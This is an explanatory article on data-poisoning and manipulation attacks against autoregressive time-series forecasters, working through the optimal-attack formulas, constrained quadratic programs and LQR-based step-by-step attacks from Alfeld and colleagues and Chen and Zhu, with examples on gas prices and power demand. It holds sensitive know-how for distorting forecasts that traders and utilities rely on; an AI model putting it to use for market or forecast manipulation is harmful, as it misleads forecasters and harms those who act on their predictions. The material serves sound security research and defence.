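# Poisoning autoregressive time-series forecasters by manipulating observed values

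## How an autoregressive forecast works and where it can be altered

An autoregressive model forecasts a series of numbers from the series' own recent past. For example, it might predict tomorrow's gas price as a weighted sum of the last few days' prices. Anyone who can change those recent values can therefore steer the forecast without changing the model. Traders, utilities and advertisers commit money based on such forecasts. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) showed how an attacker could compute the best changes to make. Later work covers attackers who act day by day and attackers who target the data used to estimate the weights.

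### The model and its recursive forecast

An autoregressive model of order p, written AR(p), has the form

xₜ = α + θ₁xₜ₋₁ + θ₂xₜ₋₂ + … + θₚxₜ₋ₚ + wₜ

Here xₜ is the value at time t, α is a constant, and the weights θ₁ to θₚ determine how much each of the last p values counts. The term wₜ is random noise that averages zero. Nobody can predict the noise, so the forecaster (the person or firm that runs the model and acts on its forecasts) sets it to zero. Subtracting the series' average from every value usually removes the need for the constant, and the example below has none.

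The formula reaches one step ahead. To look further, the forecaster feeds each prediction back into the formula as if it were an observation, which makes a recursive forecast. The running example of Alfeld and colleagues is an AR(2) model with a weight of 0.5 on the last value and −0.6 on the one before. Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2. The rest of the week follows:

- Wednesday: 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4
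- Thursday: 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1
- Friday: 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74

Friday's forecast contains no observation directly, only two earlier forecasts. Both of those come from Monday and Tuesday, though, and substitution brings the dependence into the open. Thursday, for instance, is 0.5 × (−0.6 × Monday + 0.5 × Tuesday) − 0.6 × Tuesday. Collecting terms gives:

- Wednesday = −0.6 × Monday + 0.5 × Tuesday
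- Thursday = −0.3 × Monday − 0.35 × Tuesday
- Friday = 0.21 × Monday − 0.475 × Tuesday

The whole forecast is thus the vector of the two observed values multiplied by a matrix with rows (−0.6, 0.5), (−0.3, −0.35) and (0.21, −0.475). Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017) write any linear forecast in this form in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*.

A smaller matrix generates all three rows. This forecast matrix, C, has rows (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.5), and it multiplies a column of the two most recent values, with the older on top. Multiplying C by (1, 2) gives (2, 0.4), which is Tuesday's value followed by Wednesday's forecast. Multiplying by C again gives (0.4, −1), the forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday, and each further multiplication moves one day ahead. The bottom rows of C, C² and C³ are the Wednesday, Thursday and Friday rows above. If the model has a constant, the column gains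 one more entry that always equals 1.

### How far one altered value reaches

Suppose someone raises one of the two observed values by 1.

| Observed values | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1, Tuesday 2 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.74 |
| Monday 2, Tuesday 2 | −0.2 | −1.3 | −0.53 |
| Monday 1, Tuesday 3 | 0.9 | −1.35 | −1.215 |

Raising Tuesday's value raises Wednesday's forecast and lowers the other two. By contrast, when a spam filter has fixed rules, a spammer who rewords one message changes only the verdict on that message. An attacker of a time series can alter several forecasts by falsifying one figure, but has less freedom to choose the changes, because raising Wednesday's forecast through Tuesday's value also lowers Thursday's.

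How long the disturbance lasts depends on whether the model is stationary. A weakly stationary series has a constant mean, and the covariance between two of its values depends only on how far apart they are in time. An AR(p) model is stationary if every root of zᵖ − θ₁zᵖ⁻¹ − … − θₚ = 0, real or complex, has an absolute value below 1. (Some textbooks write the equation in terms of 1/z, in which case the equivalent condition is that every root lies outside the unit circle.) In the example, the equation is z² − 0.5z + 0.6 = 0, and both roots have absolute value √0.6, about 0.77, so the model is stationary. An altered value causes swings whose size is multiplied by about 0.77 at each step, which leaves about 8% of the original size after ten steps.

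The 2017 paper by Alfeld and colleagues has a teaching example that is not stationary. Its weights are 1.5 and −1, its roots have an absolute value of exactly 1, and a changed price sets off an oscillation in the forecasts that never dies out. A simpler example is an AR(1) model with a weight of 1, which predicts that tomorrow's value will equal today's, so adding 1 to today's value adds 1 to every later forecast. Stationarity therefore matters a good deal to an attacker who targets distant dates, but the attack method does not require it. Alfeld and colleagues used only stationary models in their 2016 experiments on synthetic data because such models are common in practice, and they note that the calculation also works for non-stationary models.

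Even without tampering, the errors of a recursive forecast accumulate as the horizon lengthens, according to *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011), which describes recursion as the oldest and most intuitive strategy. The main alternative is the direct strategy, which fits a separate model for each step ahead. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), recursion makes better use of the data when the model has the right form, while the direct strategy is more robust when the form is wrong. Many neural forecasters, including the nine architectures in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026), produce all the steps in one pass.

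Removing recursion would not prevent this manipulation. A direct linear forecaster would estimate a separate pair of weights for each of Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, whereas the recursive forecaster derives all three pairs from one. The direct forecasts would still be a matrix times Monday's and Tuesday's values, so a false Tuesday value would change every forecast that gives Tuesday a nonzero weight. The forecasts move together because they share the same few inputs.

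### Three points of attack

In a reported-value attack, the attacker falsifies the figures that reach the forecaster without changing the real process. The simplest example is a company that misstates its past profits to a buyer. The 2016 paper uses "cooking the books" to motivate a setting in which the attacker sees every past value before choosing any change. Similarly, if a website forecasts its traffic for ad placement, the owner of a botnet (a set of hijacked computers) can generate false page visits, which raise the count without adding interested readers. Unlike the company, which can revise old figures, the botnet owner can't add visits to past days and has to choose each day's traffic before knowing the next day's.

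An attacker can also change the real process, which is a state attack. *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) studies an attacker who disturbs the environment that produces the series, aiming to make the forecasts follow a chosen path with the least effort. The 2016 paper gives an example of a state attack. A paper mill buys power on the wholesale market while someone else forecasts electricity use, and the mill can raise its consumption by switching on heaters or lower it by cutting production.

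The heater example comes from a real dispute, which the 2016 paper cites in a footnote. In late 2011, Microsoft faced a six-figure penalty from the utility that served its data centre in a small community in Washington state. The company ran huge heaters just to waste power and threatened to continue, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft Dodges $210,000 Fine By Wasting Millions Of Watts Of Electricity*. Popular Science reports that the penalty was for overestimating the company's power needs, while the New York Times story carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2012) has "underestimating". The first version makes more sense, since burning extra power would close a gap between a high estimate and low use. Microsoft was trying to pressure a utility, not alter a forecast, so the case shows only that one large customer can deliberately change real demand.

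The weekly example shows how a state attack differs from a false report, assuming the real process follows the same rule as the model, without noise. If someone misreports Tuesday's value as 3, Wednesday's real value is still 0.4. On Wednesday evening the forecaster uses 3 and 0.4 and predicts −1.6 for Thursday instead of −1. By Thursday evening the false number is no longer one of the last two values, and the forecast for Friday is back to −0.74. If a state attack makes Tuesday's real value 3, the real values for Wednesday and Thursday become 0.9 and −1.35, and on Thursday evening the forecast for Friday is −1.215.

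That forecast is also correct. When the model matches the environment and the attacker acts only once, forecasts altered by a state attack come true. They mislead when the attacker keeps interfering after the forecaster has committed to a decision, or when the environment follows a different rule from the model. The mill's heaters are probably an example of the second case. Once they are off, they may have no effect on Wednesday's demand, yet an autoregressive model will carry Tuesday's high reading forward.

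The remaining point of attack is the data from which the forecaster estimates the weights. A training-time attack changes the weights themselves, here 0.5 and −0.6, and so distorts every later forecast even if all later observations are unaltered. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) describes an owner selling a company to a buyer who fits a model to its quarterly profits. The owner can change the profit figures without lying by moving a sale or a large purchase from one quarter to another, which can be legal. The buyer may use the same past profits both to estimate the weights and as the starting values of the forecast, so a single alteration can affect both.

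### The word "poisoning"

The 2016 paper calls its subject data poisoning, although its model is fixed and the attacker changes only the inputs. Most specialists now reserve that term for attacks at the training stage, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) does in its classification of attacks on machine learning. Under that classification, modifying the inputs of a finished model at deployment is evasion, so only a training-time attack on a forecaster is poisoning.

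The meaning of "poisoning" was unsettled from the start. In 2016 Alfeld and colleagues themselves compared their attacker's aim to that of a spammer evading a filter. A year later the same three researchers wrote of "test-set attacks" but still counted them as one of two forms of data poisoning, and the 2019 paper describes the 2016 attack as a deployment-time one. Below, "poisoning" has the older, wider sense of any deliberate change to observed values. Where the difference matters, the attacks are called reported-value, state or training-time attacks.

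### What the attacker wants and knows

The attacker has a target, which is the set of forecast values they want the forecaster to produce. In the weekly example, the target is three numbers, one each for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. The attacker weighs how close the forecast comes to the target against the effort of making the changes and any limits on them.

How well the attacker can do this depends on how much they know about the model. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when they have little or none, and gray-box in between. Most of the mathematics assumes a white-box attack, which gives the forecaster a worst case to plan for. The 2017 paper deliberately makes this assumption by supposing that the forecaster publishes the model.

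The assumption is less generous to the attacker than it looks, because a recursive forecast gives its own model away. Take an attacker who knows only that the model has order 2 and no constant, that Tuesday's value was 2, and that the forecasts are 0.4, −1 and −0.74. Thursday's and Friday's forecasts must satisfy

θ₁ × 0.4 + θ₂ × 2 = −1

θ₁ × (−1) + θ₂ × 0.4 = −0.74

and the only solution is θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.6. Wednesday's forecast then reveals that Monday's value was 1. Real observations would need far more data to yield the weights, since noise blurs them, but a recursive forecast contains no noise. Rounding gives the forecaster little cover. With the three forecasts cut to one decimal place, the same equations return about 0.46 and −0.59. A direct forecaster gives away less, because its successive forecasts do not obey a common rule.

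For a state attack, the attacker also needs to know the environment's rule. Published forecasts show this rule only to the extent that the forecaster's model matches it. In the white-box setting, Chen and Zhu assume that the attacker knows both the environment's rule and the forecaster's model. In the black-box setting, their attacker must first use observations to estimate whatever it doesn't know.

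## Choosing all the changes at once

An attacker who can revise old figures, like the company with its past profits, can run the forecaster's model on the true values and then change several of them in whatever combination works best. Alfeld and colleagues solved the white-box version of this case in 2016. An attacker who has to choose each change before seeing the next value can never do better, so the solution also gives an upper limit on what a botnet owner could achieve with the same number of false visits.

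### Moving one forecast

Suppose the attacker in the weekly example wants to lift Friday's forecast from −0.74 to 0 and doesn't care about Wednesday or Thursday. Call the change to Monday δ₁ and the change to Tuesday δ₂. Given the weights of the two days in Friday's forecast, the changes must satisfy

0.21 δ₁ − 0.475 δ₂ = 0.74

Many pairs of changes to Monday and Tuesday produce the required shift of 0.74. Changing one day alone would mean raising Monday by 3.52 or lowering Tuesday by 1.56. If the attacker measures effort by the sum of the squared changes, the pair that takes the least effort is proportional to the two weights, 0.21 and −0.475. Multiplying both weights by 0.74 / (0.21² + 0.475²), which is about 2.74, gives +0.58 for Monday and −1.30 for Tuesday. The sum of squares is then 2.03, against 2.43 for changing Tuesday alone and 12.4 for changing Monday alone.

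With inputs of 1.58 and 0.70, the forecaster now predicts −0.60 for Wednesday, −0.72 for Thursday and 0 for Friday. Wednesday's forecast has moved by 1.00, more than Friday's. An attacker who looks only at the target day can easily change another day's forecast more.

When the model is stationary, forecasts further ahead are harder to shift because the effect of an altered value fades over time. Raising the forecast ten days ahead by the same 0.74 would take changes with a combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) of about 10, compared with 1.42 for Friday's forecast.

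### The general formula

The same reasoning works for any number of forecasts. Let f be the column of forecasts without tampering, t the target, and g = t − f the gap between them. Let M be the matrix that turns observed values into forecasts, such as the three-row matrix of the weekly example. After the changes δ, the forecasts are f + Mδ, and they miss the target by Mδ − g. The attacker minimises

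(Mδ − g)ᵀW(Mδ − g) + λδᵀHδ

The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row. If W is a diagonal matrix, the first term is the sum of the squared misses, each multiplied by a weight for how much the attacker cares about that day. H likewise weights the effort of changing each observed value, and the effort weight λ sets how much that effort counts relative to missing the target.

Multiplying out gives

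δᵀ(MᵀWM + λH)δ − 2gᵀWMδ + gᵀWg

The last term does not depend on δ, so the attacker can ignore it. With a single change, what remains would be a parabola. With several it is a bowl, and its lowest point lies where the slope is zero in every direction:

δ = (MᵀWM + λH)⁻¹MᵀWg

The matrix to invert has one row per observed value, so for an AR(5) model it is 5 by 5 however far ahead the target reaches. A laptop inverts it in well under a second. Adding a constant to the model changes f but not M, so the formula still holds.

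The formula that Alfeld and colleagues print has 2λ where this one has λ. They halve the loss term but not the effort term, so the same λ counts effort twice as heavily in their version. They also write M as a product, SʰZ, where h is the number of forecasts, S is a matrix that moves the series forward one step and Z pads the changes with zeros. Their example uses a weight of √2 to make Friday matter twice as much, but their W multiplies squared misses, so counting Friday's squared miss double takes a weight of 2.

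For the attack on Friday alone, W has a 1 for Friday and zeros elsewhere. With equal effort on both days and λ = 0.1, the formula gives +0.42 for Monday and −0.95 for Tuesday. Friday's forecast rises only to −0.20, because closing the remaining gap would add more to the effort penalty than it would take off the forecast error. As λ shrinks towards zero, the changes approach +0.58 and −1.30. At exactly zero the inverse does not exist, because infinitely many pairs bring Friday to 0 and, without an effort penalty, they are all equally good.

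Alfeld and colleagues illustrate this kind of soft limit with the paper mill, which pays for every change through extra electricity or lost revenue. They assume that lowering use by a kilowatt-hour costs as much as raising it, and admit that a real mill's costs would be more complicated than a quadratic. H can still represent some of the detail. If Tuesday's value is four times as costly to change as Monday's, the cheapest way to bring Friday's forecast to 0 becomes adding 1.55 to Monday's value and subtracting 0.87 from Tuesday's.

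### Targets that no change can reach

Even an attacker who can change the observed values without limit cannot produce every forecast. In the weekly example, they can choose Wednesday's and Thursday's forecasts freely, but the forecaster then computes Friday's as 0.5 × Thursday − 0.6 × Wednesday. Alfeld and colleagues use the target 1, 10, 10. If the first two forecasts are 1 and 10, Friday's is 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4, so no pair of observed values produces all three target values.

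The reachable forecasts form a plane inside the three-dimensional space of all possible targets. An AR(p) model lets the attacker set the first p forecasts, provided the model's last weight isn't zero, and those determine the rest. The attacker's best choice is the point on the plane closest to the target. Finding it is an ordinary least squares problem, the same method used to fit a line to scattered data. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, describes the solution geometrically in the same way. For the target 1, 10, 10, with errors in all three forecasts weighted equally, the closest reachable forecast is −1.09, 11.74, 6.52.

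Alfeld and colleagues call the remaining gap the attacker's disappointment. They compare it to approximation error in learning theory, the error that remains because no model of the chosen kind fits the truth exactly. Here the squared gap is 19.5. Disappointment measures only the mismatch between the target and the model, not how much tampering the closest forecast would take. To produce that forecast here, the attacker would need to report about −15 for Monday and −20 for Tuesday, when the true values are 1 and 2.

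Modest targets can also be out of reach. Suppose the attacker weighs all three days equally and wants to raise Friday's forecast to 0 while leaving the other two at 0.4 and −1. The closest reachable forecast is 0.12, −0.77, −0.46. Friday's value rises by 0.28 instead of 0.74, and the other two shift visibly. Giving Friday more weight brings its forecast nearer to 0 but pushes the other two further from their original values. This makes it hard for an attacker to change the forecast for one distant date in a low-order model without visibly changing the others.

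### Hard limits on the changes

Attackers often face limits that no amount of effort can overcome. Alfeld and colleagues treat two such cases. In both, the loss stays quadratic and the limits are linear inequalities in δ, so the task is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that free software has long been able to solve. They used the cvxopt package.

In the first case, the botnet can create at most β false page visits each day, because it controls a finite number of computers, and it cannot remove real visitors. Each day's change must therefore lie between 0 and β. For two days, this gives four inequalities: δ₁ ≤ β, δ₂ ≤ β, −δ₁ ≤ 0 and −δ₂ ≤ 0.

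The second case comes from futures markets. Two traders agree on a gas price on 18 September, and a week later one pays the other the difference between that price and the market price. Each does better if the other forecasts badly, so each has a motive to corrupt the other's inputs. The attacker can use a store of gas to raise past values but not to lower them, so the changes must be zero or more, and their sum may not exceed β.

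The two limits lead to different attacks when an attacker wants to push Thursday's forecast down. Raising Monday by 1 lowers Thursday by 0.3, and raising Tuesday by 1 lowers it by 0.35. A botnet that can change each day by at most 1 raises both days and brings Thursday from −1 to −1.65. A trader limited to a total change of 1 uses it all on Tuesday and brings Thursday to −1.35.

Here is what various limits cost an attacker who wants Friday's forecast at 0:

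| Limit | Change to Monday | Change to Tuesday | Friday's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, smallest change | +0.58 | −1.30 | 0 |
| Effort weight 0.1, no hard limit | +0.42 | −0.95 | −0.20 |
| At most 1 per day, up or down | +1 | −1 | −0.055 |
| At most 1 in total, up or down | 0 | −1 | −0.265 |
| At most 1 per day, additions only | +1 | 0 | −0.53 |

A cap of 1 per day in either direction barely limits the attacker. It rules out the smallest successful attack, but a larger change to Monday makes up for most of the smaller change allowed on Tuesday, and a cap of about 1.08 is enough to reach the target. Forbidding reductions limits the attacker far more. Lowering Tuesday was the most effective change, and without it the only useful change is to Monday, which has the smaller weight, so the attacker would need a cap of 3.52. For a forecaster deciding which limits to enforce, the permitted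 direction of the changes can matter more than their permitted size.

### When the best attack is easy to find

Every limit so far keeps the problem convex. The attacker's loss is shaped like a bowl, and any weighted average of two permitted attacks is also permitted. If no small adjustment improves the attack, no large one will either, so the software can stop.

A cap on the sum of squared changes is also convex, but its boundary is curved, so it needs a slightly different solver. Alfeld and colleagues left it out of their 2016 paper for lack of space but used limits of this kind a year later.

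A limit on how many values the attacker may change is different because the average of two allowed attacks can break it. If the limit is one value, the attacker may change Monday alone or Tuesday alone, but the average of those two attacks changes both days. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, for models that forecast many related series together. Their attacker distorts the forecast of one series by altering a small number of others. They call the exact problem intractable. Their simpler workaround first finds an attack without the limit on the number of series, then keeps the few series with the largest total changes and resets the rest. The problem is much easier for a single short series. An AR(5) model has five inputs and only ten pairs of inputs, so an attacker who may change two values can solve ten small quadratic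 programs and take the best result.

The attacker's aim can also make the problem non-convex. An attractive attack pulls the forecast towards a target, while a repulsive attack pushes it as far as possible from where it would have been. Alfeld and colleagues noted in 2017 that the repulsive version is NP-hard in general under per-step caps, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The repulsive attacker is looking for the highest point of a bowl, which always lies at a corner of the permitted region, and the number of corners doubles with each additional value. With a cap of 1 per day, the weekly example has four corners, and the most damaging attack raises one day by 1 and lowers the other by 1. An AR(5) model has 32 corners, which a computer can check almost instantly, so the hardness result gives little protection to a forecaster who uses a short model.

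For neural forecasters, the attacker's objective is no longer bowl-shaped, because the forecasts are not a fixed matrix times the inputs. Recent work, including *Fre-CW* (2025) and *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), still sets a target and limits the size of the changes. A common method is projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that most improves the attack and moves the changes back inside the limit after each one. It may not find the best attack.

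### Tests on artificial series

Alfeld and colleagues tested how much better the exact solution performs than cruder methods. Their random attacker tries 100 sets of changes and keeps the best. Their greedy attacker alters one value at a time, beginning with the most recent because it feeds directly into the most forecasts. It finds the best change to that value with the others fixed, moves back one day, and never revises an earlier choice.

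Suppose the target in the weekly example is 0.3, −1.65 and −1.005, which the attacker can hit exactly by adding 1 to both days. The greedy attacker starts with Tuesday and adds 0.51, the best change if Monday stays as it is. It then adds 0.71 to Monday and stops. The resulting forecasts are 0.23, −1.39 and −0.83. This removes about 80% of the squared gap, while the exact method removes all of it.

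In the first experiment, the researchers drew four stationary AR(5) models at random. For each model, they drew 1,000 targets, each made of seven independent, normally distributed values with variance 1. They generated the observed values by running the model with random noise, after 500 steps to let it settle. The attacker could move each of the five observed values by up to 1/3 in either direction, a third of the noise's standard deviation, and weighted all seven forecasts equally. The score was the attacker's loss minus the disappointment, so a score of 0 meant the best forecast the model could produce.

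The disappointment had much the same distribution for all four models. Alfeld and colleagues expected this because they thought no model should make targets easier to reach than another. The attacker also has only five free choices for seven target values, which leaves two directions in which it cannot move the forecast. Each of these adds 1 to the squared gap on average, so the mean is exactly 2 for every such model, whatever its weights.

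The greedy attacker tended to beat the random one on the second model and lose to it on the first, and neither was clearly better on the other two. The exact method always came first, as it must, but its margin varied by model. The researchers concede that it is unclear whether the attacker gains much by using it on these four models.

They then drew 1,000 models and tried one target on each. The greedy attacker was slightly ahead of the random one in both mean and median, and both were well behind the exact method. This is better evidence for a general claim, since four models can easily be unrepresentative. Still, the random attacker is a weak baseline, because it makes only 100 attempts in a five-dimensional space, while an attacker who knows the model could make a million with almost no computation. Both experiments also leave out the worst 5% of results because the scores had long tails,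 though the first leaves them out only from the plots.

### Tests on natural gas prices

The realistic test used US natural gas prices from 2014. After subtracting the average, Alfeld and colleagues fitted an AR(5) model by the Yule-Walker method, which calculates the weights from the correlations between prices a given number of days apart. The model forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted the forecast to be 0.15 above the average on the fifth and tenth days and equal to the average on the others. The other wanted dips of the same size on the same days. Each had a total budget of 0.1, and both could only raise past prices.

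The attacker who wanted spikes achieved both and came very close to the best forecast the model could produce. The attacker who wanted dips achieved the second but fell short on the first. The model could produce the first dip, since the closest reachable forecast included it, so the limits on the changes stopped the attacker. The cause is probably the same as in the additions-only row of the table above. An attacker who may only raise past prices can lower a forecast only by raising those that have a negative weight in it, and a model fitted to prices may have few of these.

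Neither attack followed its target closely on the other eight days. That was by design, since an AR(5) model cannot match ten arbitrary values, and the attackers had given those days a tenth of the weight of the spikes and dips. However, the paper prints full weight for forecasts 0 and 9 and a weight of 0.1 for the rest, while the spikes, counting from 0, are at 4 and 9. The "0" is apparently a typo for "4", because the text says that the attackers cared most about the spike and dip days. Anyone repeating the test should run it with both sets of weights, since the printed ones give more weight to a quiet first day than to the first spike.

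The result is a demonstration on one contract over a few weeks, and its link to a real fraud is loose. In the motivating example, a trader uses stored gas to distort figures such as apparent demand, but the fitted model uses only past settlement prices, which are public. To change those prices, a trader would have to move the market itself, and the budget of 0.1 does not measure the cost of doing so.

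### How the result depends on the budget

The last experiment used the gas model again to test what a forecaster gains by restricting the attacker further, for instance through harsher legal penalties or closer inspection. Alfeld and colleagues ran 1,000 trials, each with a different target. They replaced the total budget with a cap on the size of each change, in either direction, and varied the cap between 0 and 0.5.

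With a loose cap, the greedy attacker did slightly worse than the exact method. The researchers suggest that a loose cap gives the greedy attacker more room to make an early mistake that later changes cannot repair. This gap closed as the cap tightened. The random attacker also improved relative to the exact method, since 100 guesses cover a small space better than a large one. At a cap of 0, all three are equal because no changes are allowed.

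The paper's overall conclusion that the exact attack considerably outperforms both alternatives holds across the 1,000 random models but not on the one real series. There, an attacker who adjusted past prices one at a time would have done nearly as well, so a forecaster cannot count on attackers needing an optimiser. Alfeld and colleagues used hard limits in all of these experiments and did not test the version that penalises effort, so they give no figures for how far a paper mill could move a demand forecast at a price it would be willing to pay.

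## Choosing changes step by step with a linear-quadratic regulator

A paper mill that uses its heaters to manipulate a demand forecast cannot change last week's consumption. It has to choose each day's change before it sees the next day's demand, and random variation in demand may cancel part of the effect. The one-time attack of Alfeld and colleagues therefore doesn't fit this case.

Chen and Zhu treat the mill's problem as a control problem, like keeping a ship on course in a changing wind. When the system is linear and the cost is quadratic, the problem has an exact solution, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). The solution is a policy, meaning a rule that, unlike a fixed list of changes, gives the best change for whatever value turns up.

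An ordinary regulator keeps the system itself close to a desired path. The mill instead cares about the forecasts that someone else makes from the system, which changes the formulas. Textbooks also often omit the version with both noise and a moving target, so Chen and Zhu derive the solution in an appendix.

### The environment and the forecaster as two matrices

Chen and Zhu collect everything the forecaster uses at step t in one column, called the state. It holds a 1, for the constant, followed by the last p values with the newest first. (The weekly example had the oldest value on top, but either order works if the matrices match it.) Writing sₜ for this column, the environment moves forward by the rule

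sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + B(uₜ + wₜ)

The environment matrix A contains the true rule. The column B is all zeros except for a 1 in the second entry, so the attacker's change uₜ and the noise wₜ are both added to the newest value. The forecast matrix C has the same layout as A, with the forecaster's estimated weights in place of the true ones. The second entry of Csₜ is the forecast for the next step, and higher powers of C give the later forecasts.

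Their first experiment is small enough to follow by hand. The environment's next value is 1 plus half the current value, while the forecaster has learned a slightly wrong rule, 0.9 plus 0.6 times the current value. The matrix A has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and C has rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.6). Without interference, the environment settles at 2, where the forecaster predicts 2.1 for the next step. If one rule uses fewer past values than the other, its missing weights are set to zero.

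The matrix A makes the changes carry over to later steps. If the attacker lowers one value by 1, the following values are lower by 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the next-step forecasts are lower by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15. A reported-value attack, like the one in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), has no such after-effect.

### What the attacker minimises

Let T be the last date that the forecaster predicts. If the attacker cares only about next-step forecasts, the cost is the average, over all the ways the noise might turn out, of

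Σ (forecast made at step t − its target)² + λ Σ uₜ²

The first sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1 and the second from t = 0 to T − 1. The first sum omits the forecast made at step 0 because the first change has not yet taken effect. As in the one-time attack, the effort weight λ sets how much changes to the values count relative to missed targets. At λ = 0.1, changing a value by 1 adds as much to the total as missing a target by about 0.32.

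In matrix form, the squared difference between the forecast and the target at step t is (Csₜ − zₜ)ᵀQ(Csₜ − zₜ). The second entry of the column vector zₜ is the target. Q is zero except for a 1 in its second row and second column, so only the forecast entry counts.

Chen and Zhu let the attacker observe the state sₜ before choosing the change uₜ, but not the noise wₜ that enters at the same step. The attacker therefore looks for T rules, one per step, for choosing the change based on the current state.

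### Working backwards from the last step

The solution starts at the end, where there is least to decide. Let Vₜ(s) be the lowest average cost still to come, counting the forecast made at step t, if the state at that step is s. At step T the attacker has nothing left to pay, so V is zero there. At every earlier step, V turns out to be quadratic:

Vₜ(s) = sᵀPₜs + qₜᵀs + rₜ

Here Pₜ is a matrix, qₜ a column and rₜ a number.

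Suppose the attacker has already worked out Pₜ₊₁ and qₜ₊₁ and is now at step t. The forecaster has already made the current forecast, so no change can alter that miss. What remains is to choose u to minimise the effort λu² plus the average of Vₜ₊₁ at the next state, As + B(u + w). As a function of u, this is a parabola:

(λ + BᵀPₜ₊₁B)u² + (2BᵀPₜ₊₁As + Bᵀqₜ₊₁)u + terms without u

Its lowest point gives the policy:

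uₜ = −(2BᵀPₜ₊₁Asₜ + Bᵀqₜ₊₁) / (2D), where D = λ + BᵀPₜ₊₁B

The expression looks heavier than it is. BᵀPₜ₊₁B is simply the number in the second row and second column of Pₜ₊₁, and the whole rule is the state times a row of fixed numbers, plus a constant. Putting the best u back into the cost produces the three quantities for step t:

Pₜ = CᵀQC + AᵀPₜ₊₁A − AᵀPₜ₊₁BBᵀPₜ₊₁A / D

qₜ = −2CᵀQzₜ + Aᵀqₜ₊₁ − AᵀPₜ₊₁BBᵀqₜ₊₁ / D

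rₜ = zₜᵀQzₜ + rₜ₊₁ + σ²BᵀPₜ₊₁B − (Bᵀqₜ₊₁)² / (4D)

In the formula for Pₜ, the first term is the cost of missing the target now. The second is the later cost if the attacker makes no change at this step, and the third is how much the best change reduces the total cost. Chen and Zhu write the last two terms as an equivalent single product containing an inverse matrix.

The noise variance σ² appears only in rₜ, which does not enter the policy. When w averages zero, the average of (m + u + w)² is (m + u)² + σ², so noise raises the parabola by a fixed amount without moving its lowest point. This raises the expected value of the attacker's objective but doesn't change the policy, so the attacker doesn't need to know how noisy the environment is. The changes still vary from one run to the next, because they depend on values that the noise has affected.

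The formula also sets the final change, at step T − 1, to zero, because Pᴛ and qᴛ are both zero. The attacker would gain nothing from a change at that step, because it first affects the value at step T, and forecasts made from that value are for dates beyond the horizon.

The attacker does all of this arithmetic before the attack begins. For an AR(5) model and a year of daily forecasts, this takes 365 rounds of multiplying 6-by-6 matrices. Then, each day, the attacker applies that day's rule to the latest values.

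### A three-step attack by hand

This example uses the small environment above, with a starting value of 0, a target of 1 for every next-step forecast, T = 3, λ = 0.1 and, for now, no noise. The attacker chooses u₀, u₁ and u₂, and the forecasts made at steps 1 and 2 count toward the cost. If the attacker changes nothing, the values at those steps are 1 and 1.5, the forecasts are 1.5 and 1.8, and the cost is 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89.

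Because the state is a 1 and a single value x, V is an ordinary quadratic in x. The forecast made from x misses the target by 0.9 + 0.6x − 1, so going backwards:

- At step 2, u₂ = 0 and the only cost left is the current miss, V₂(x) = (0.6x − 0.1)².
- At step 1, the next value will be 1 + 0.5x + u. Minimising 0.1u² + V₂ gives the rule u₁ = −0.652 − 0.391x. Adding the miss at step 1 gives V₁(x) = 0.380x² − 0.055x + 0.064.
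- At step 0, the next value will be 1 + u. Minimising 0.1u² + V₁(1 + u) gives u₀ = −0.734.

We now work forwards again. The value at step 1 is 1 − 0.734 = 0.266, so the rule gives u₁ = −0.652 − 0.391 × 0.266 = −0.756, and the value at step 2 is 0.377.

| Attack | First change | Second change | Forecast at step 1 | Forecast at step 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 0.890 |
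| Greedy | −0.65 | −0.79 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.134 |
| LQR | −0.73 | −0.76 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 0.131 |

Effort accounts for 0.111 of the LQR attacker's cost of 0.131. As in the one-time attack, the effort penalty leaves both forecasts slightly short of the target.

The greedy attacker in Chen and Zhu's paper minimises the effort of the current change plus the miss of the next forecast. It looks one step ahead because a change made now cannot alter a forecast already made. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), which studies attacks on models that keep learning from a stream of data, uses a greedy attacker that looks one step ahead for the same reason. In the formulas above, the greedy attacker treats each next forecast as the last one that counts. For u₁, the next forecast is the last one, so both attackers use the same rule. For u₀, the LQR attacker pushes harder because half of the first change is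 still in place at step 2, which reduces the work left to do.

The costs differ by only about 2%. In this environment a change fades quickly and always moves later forecasts in the direction the attacker wants, so ignoring its later effects does little harm.

Without noise, the attacker could also have found both changes, −0.734 and −0.756, by solving two equations together, as in the one-time attack. The policy's advantage comes from adapting to noise. If a random disturbance leaves the value at step 1 at 0.466 instead of 0.266, the rule gives a second change of −0.83. An attacker following a fixed list would still use −0.756 and end up further from the target.

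In this example, noise with variance σ² adds 0.81σ² to the average cost of the fixed list and 0.74σ² to that of the policy. For an attacker who knew all the noise in advance, whom *Attacks on Online Learners* would class as clairvoyant, the increase would be only 0.15σ². With the standard deviation of 0.1 in Chen and Zhu's experiment, all three increases are below 0.01. Reacting matters more when the noise is large or when disturbances last longer.

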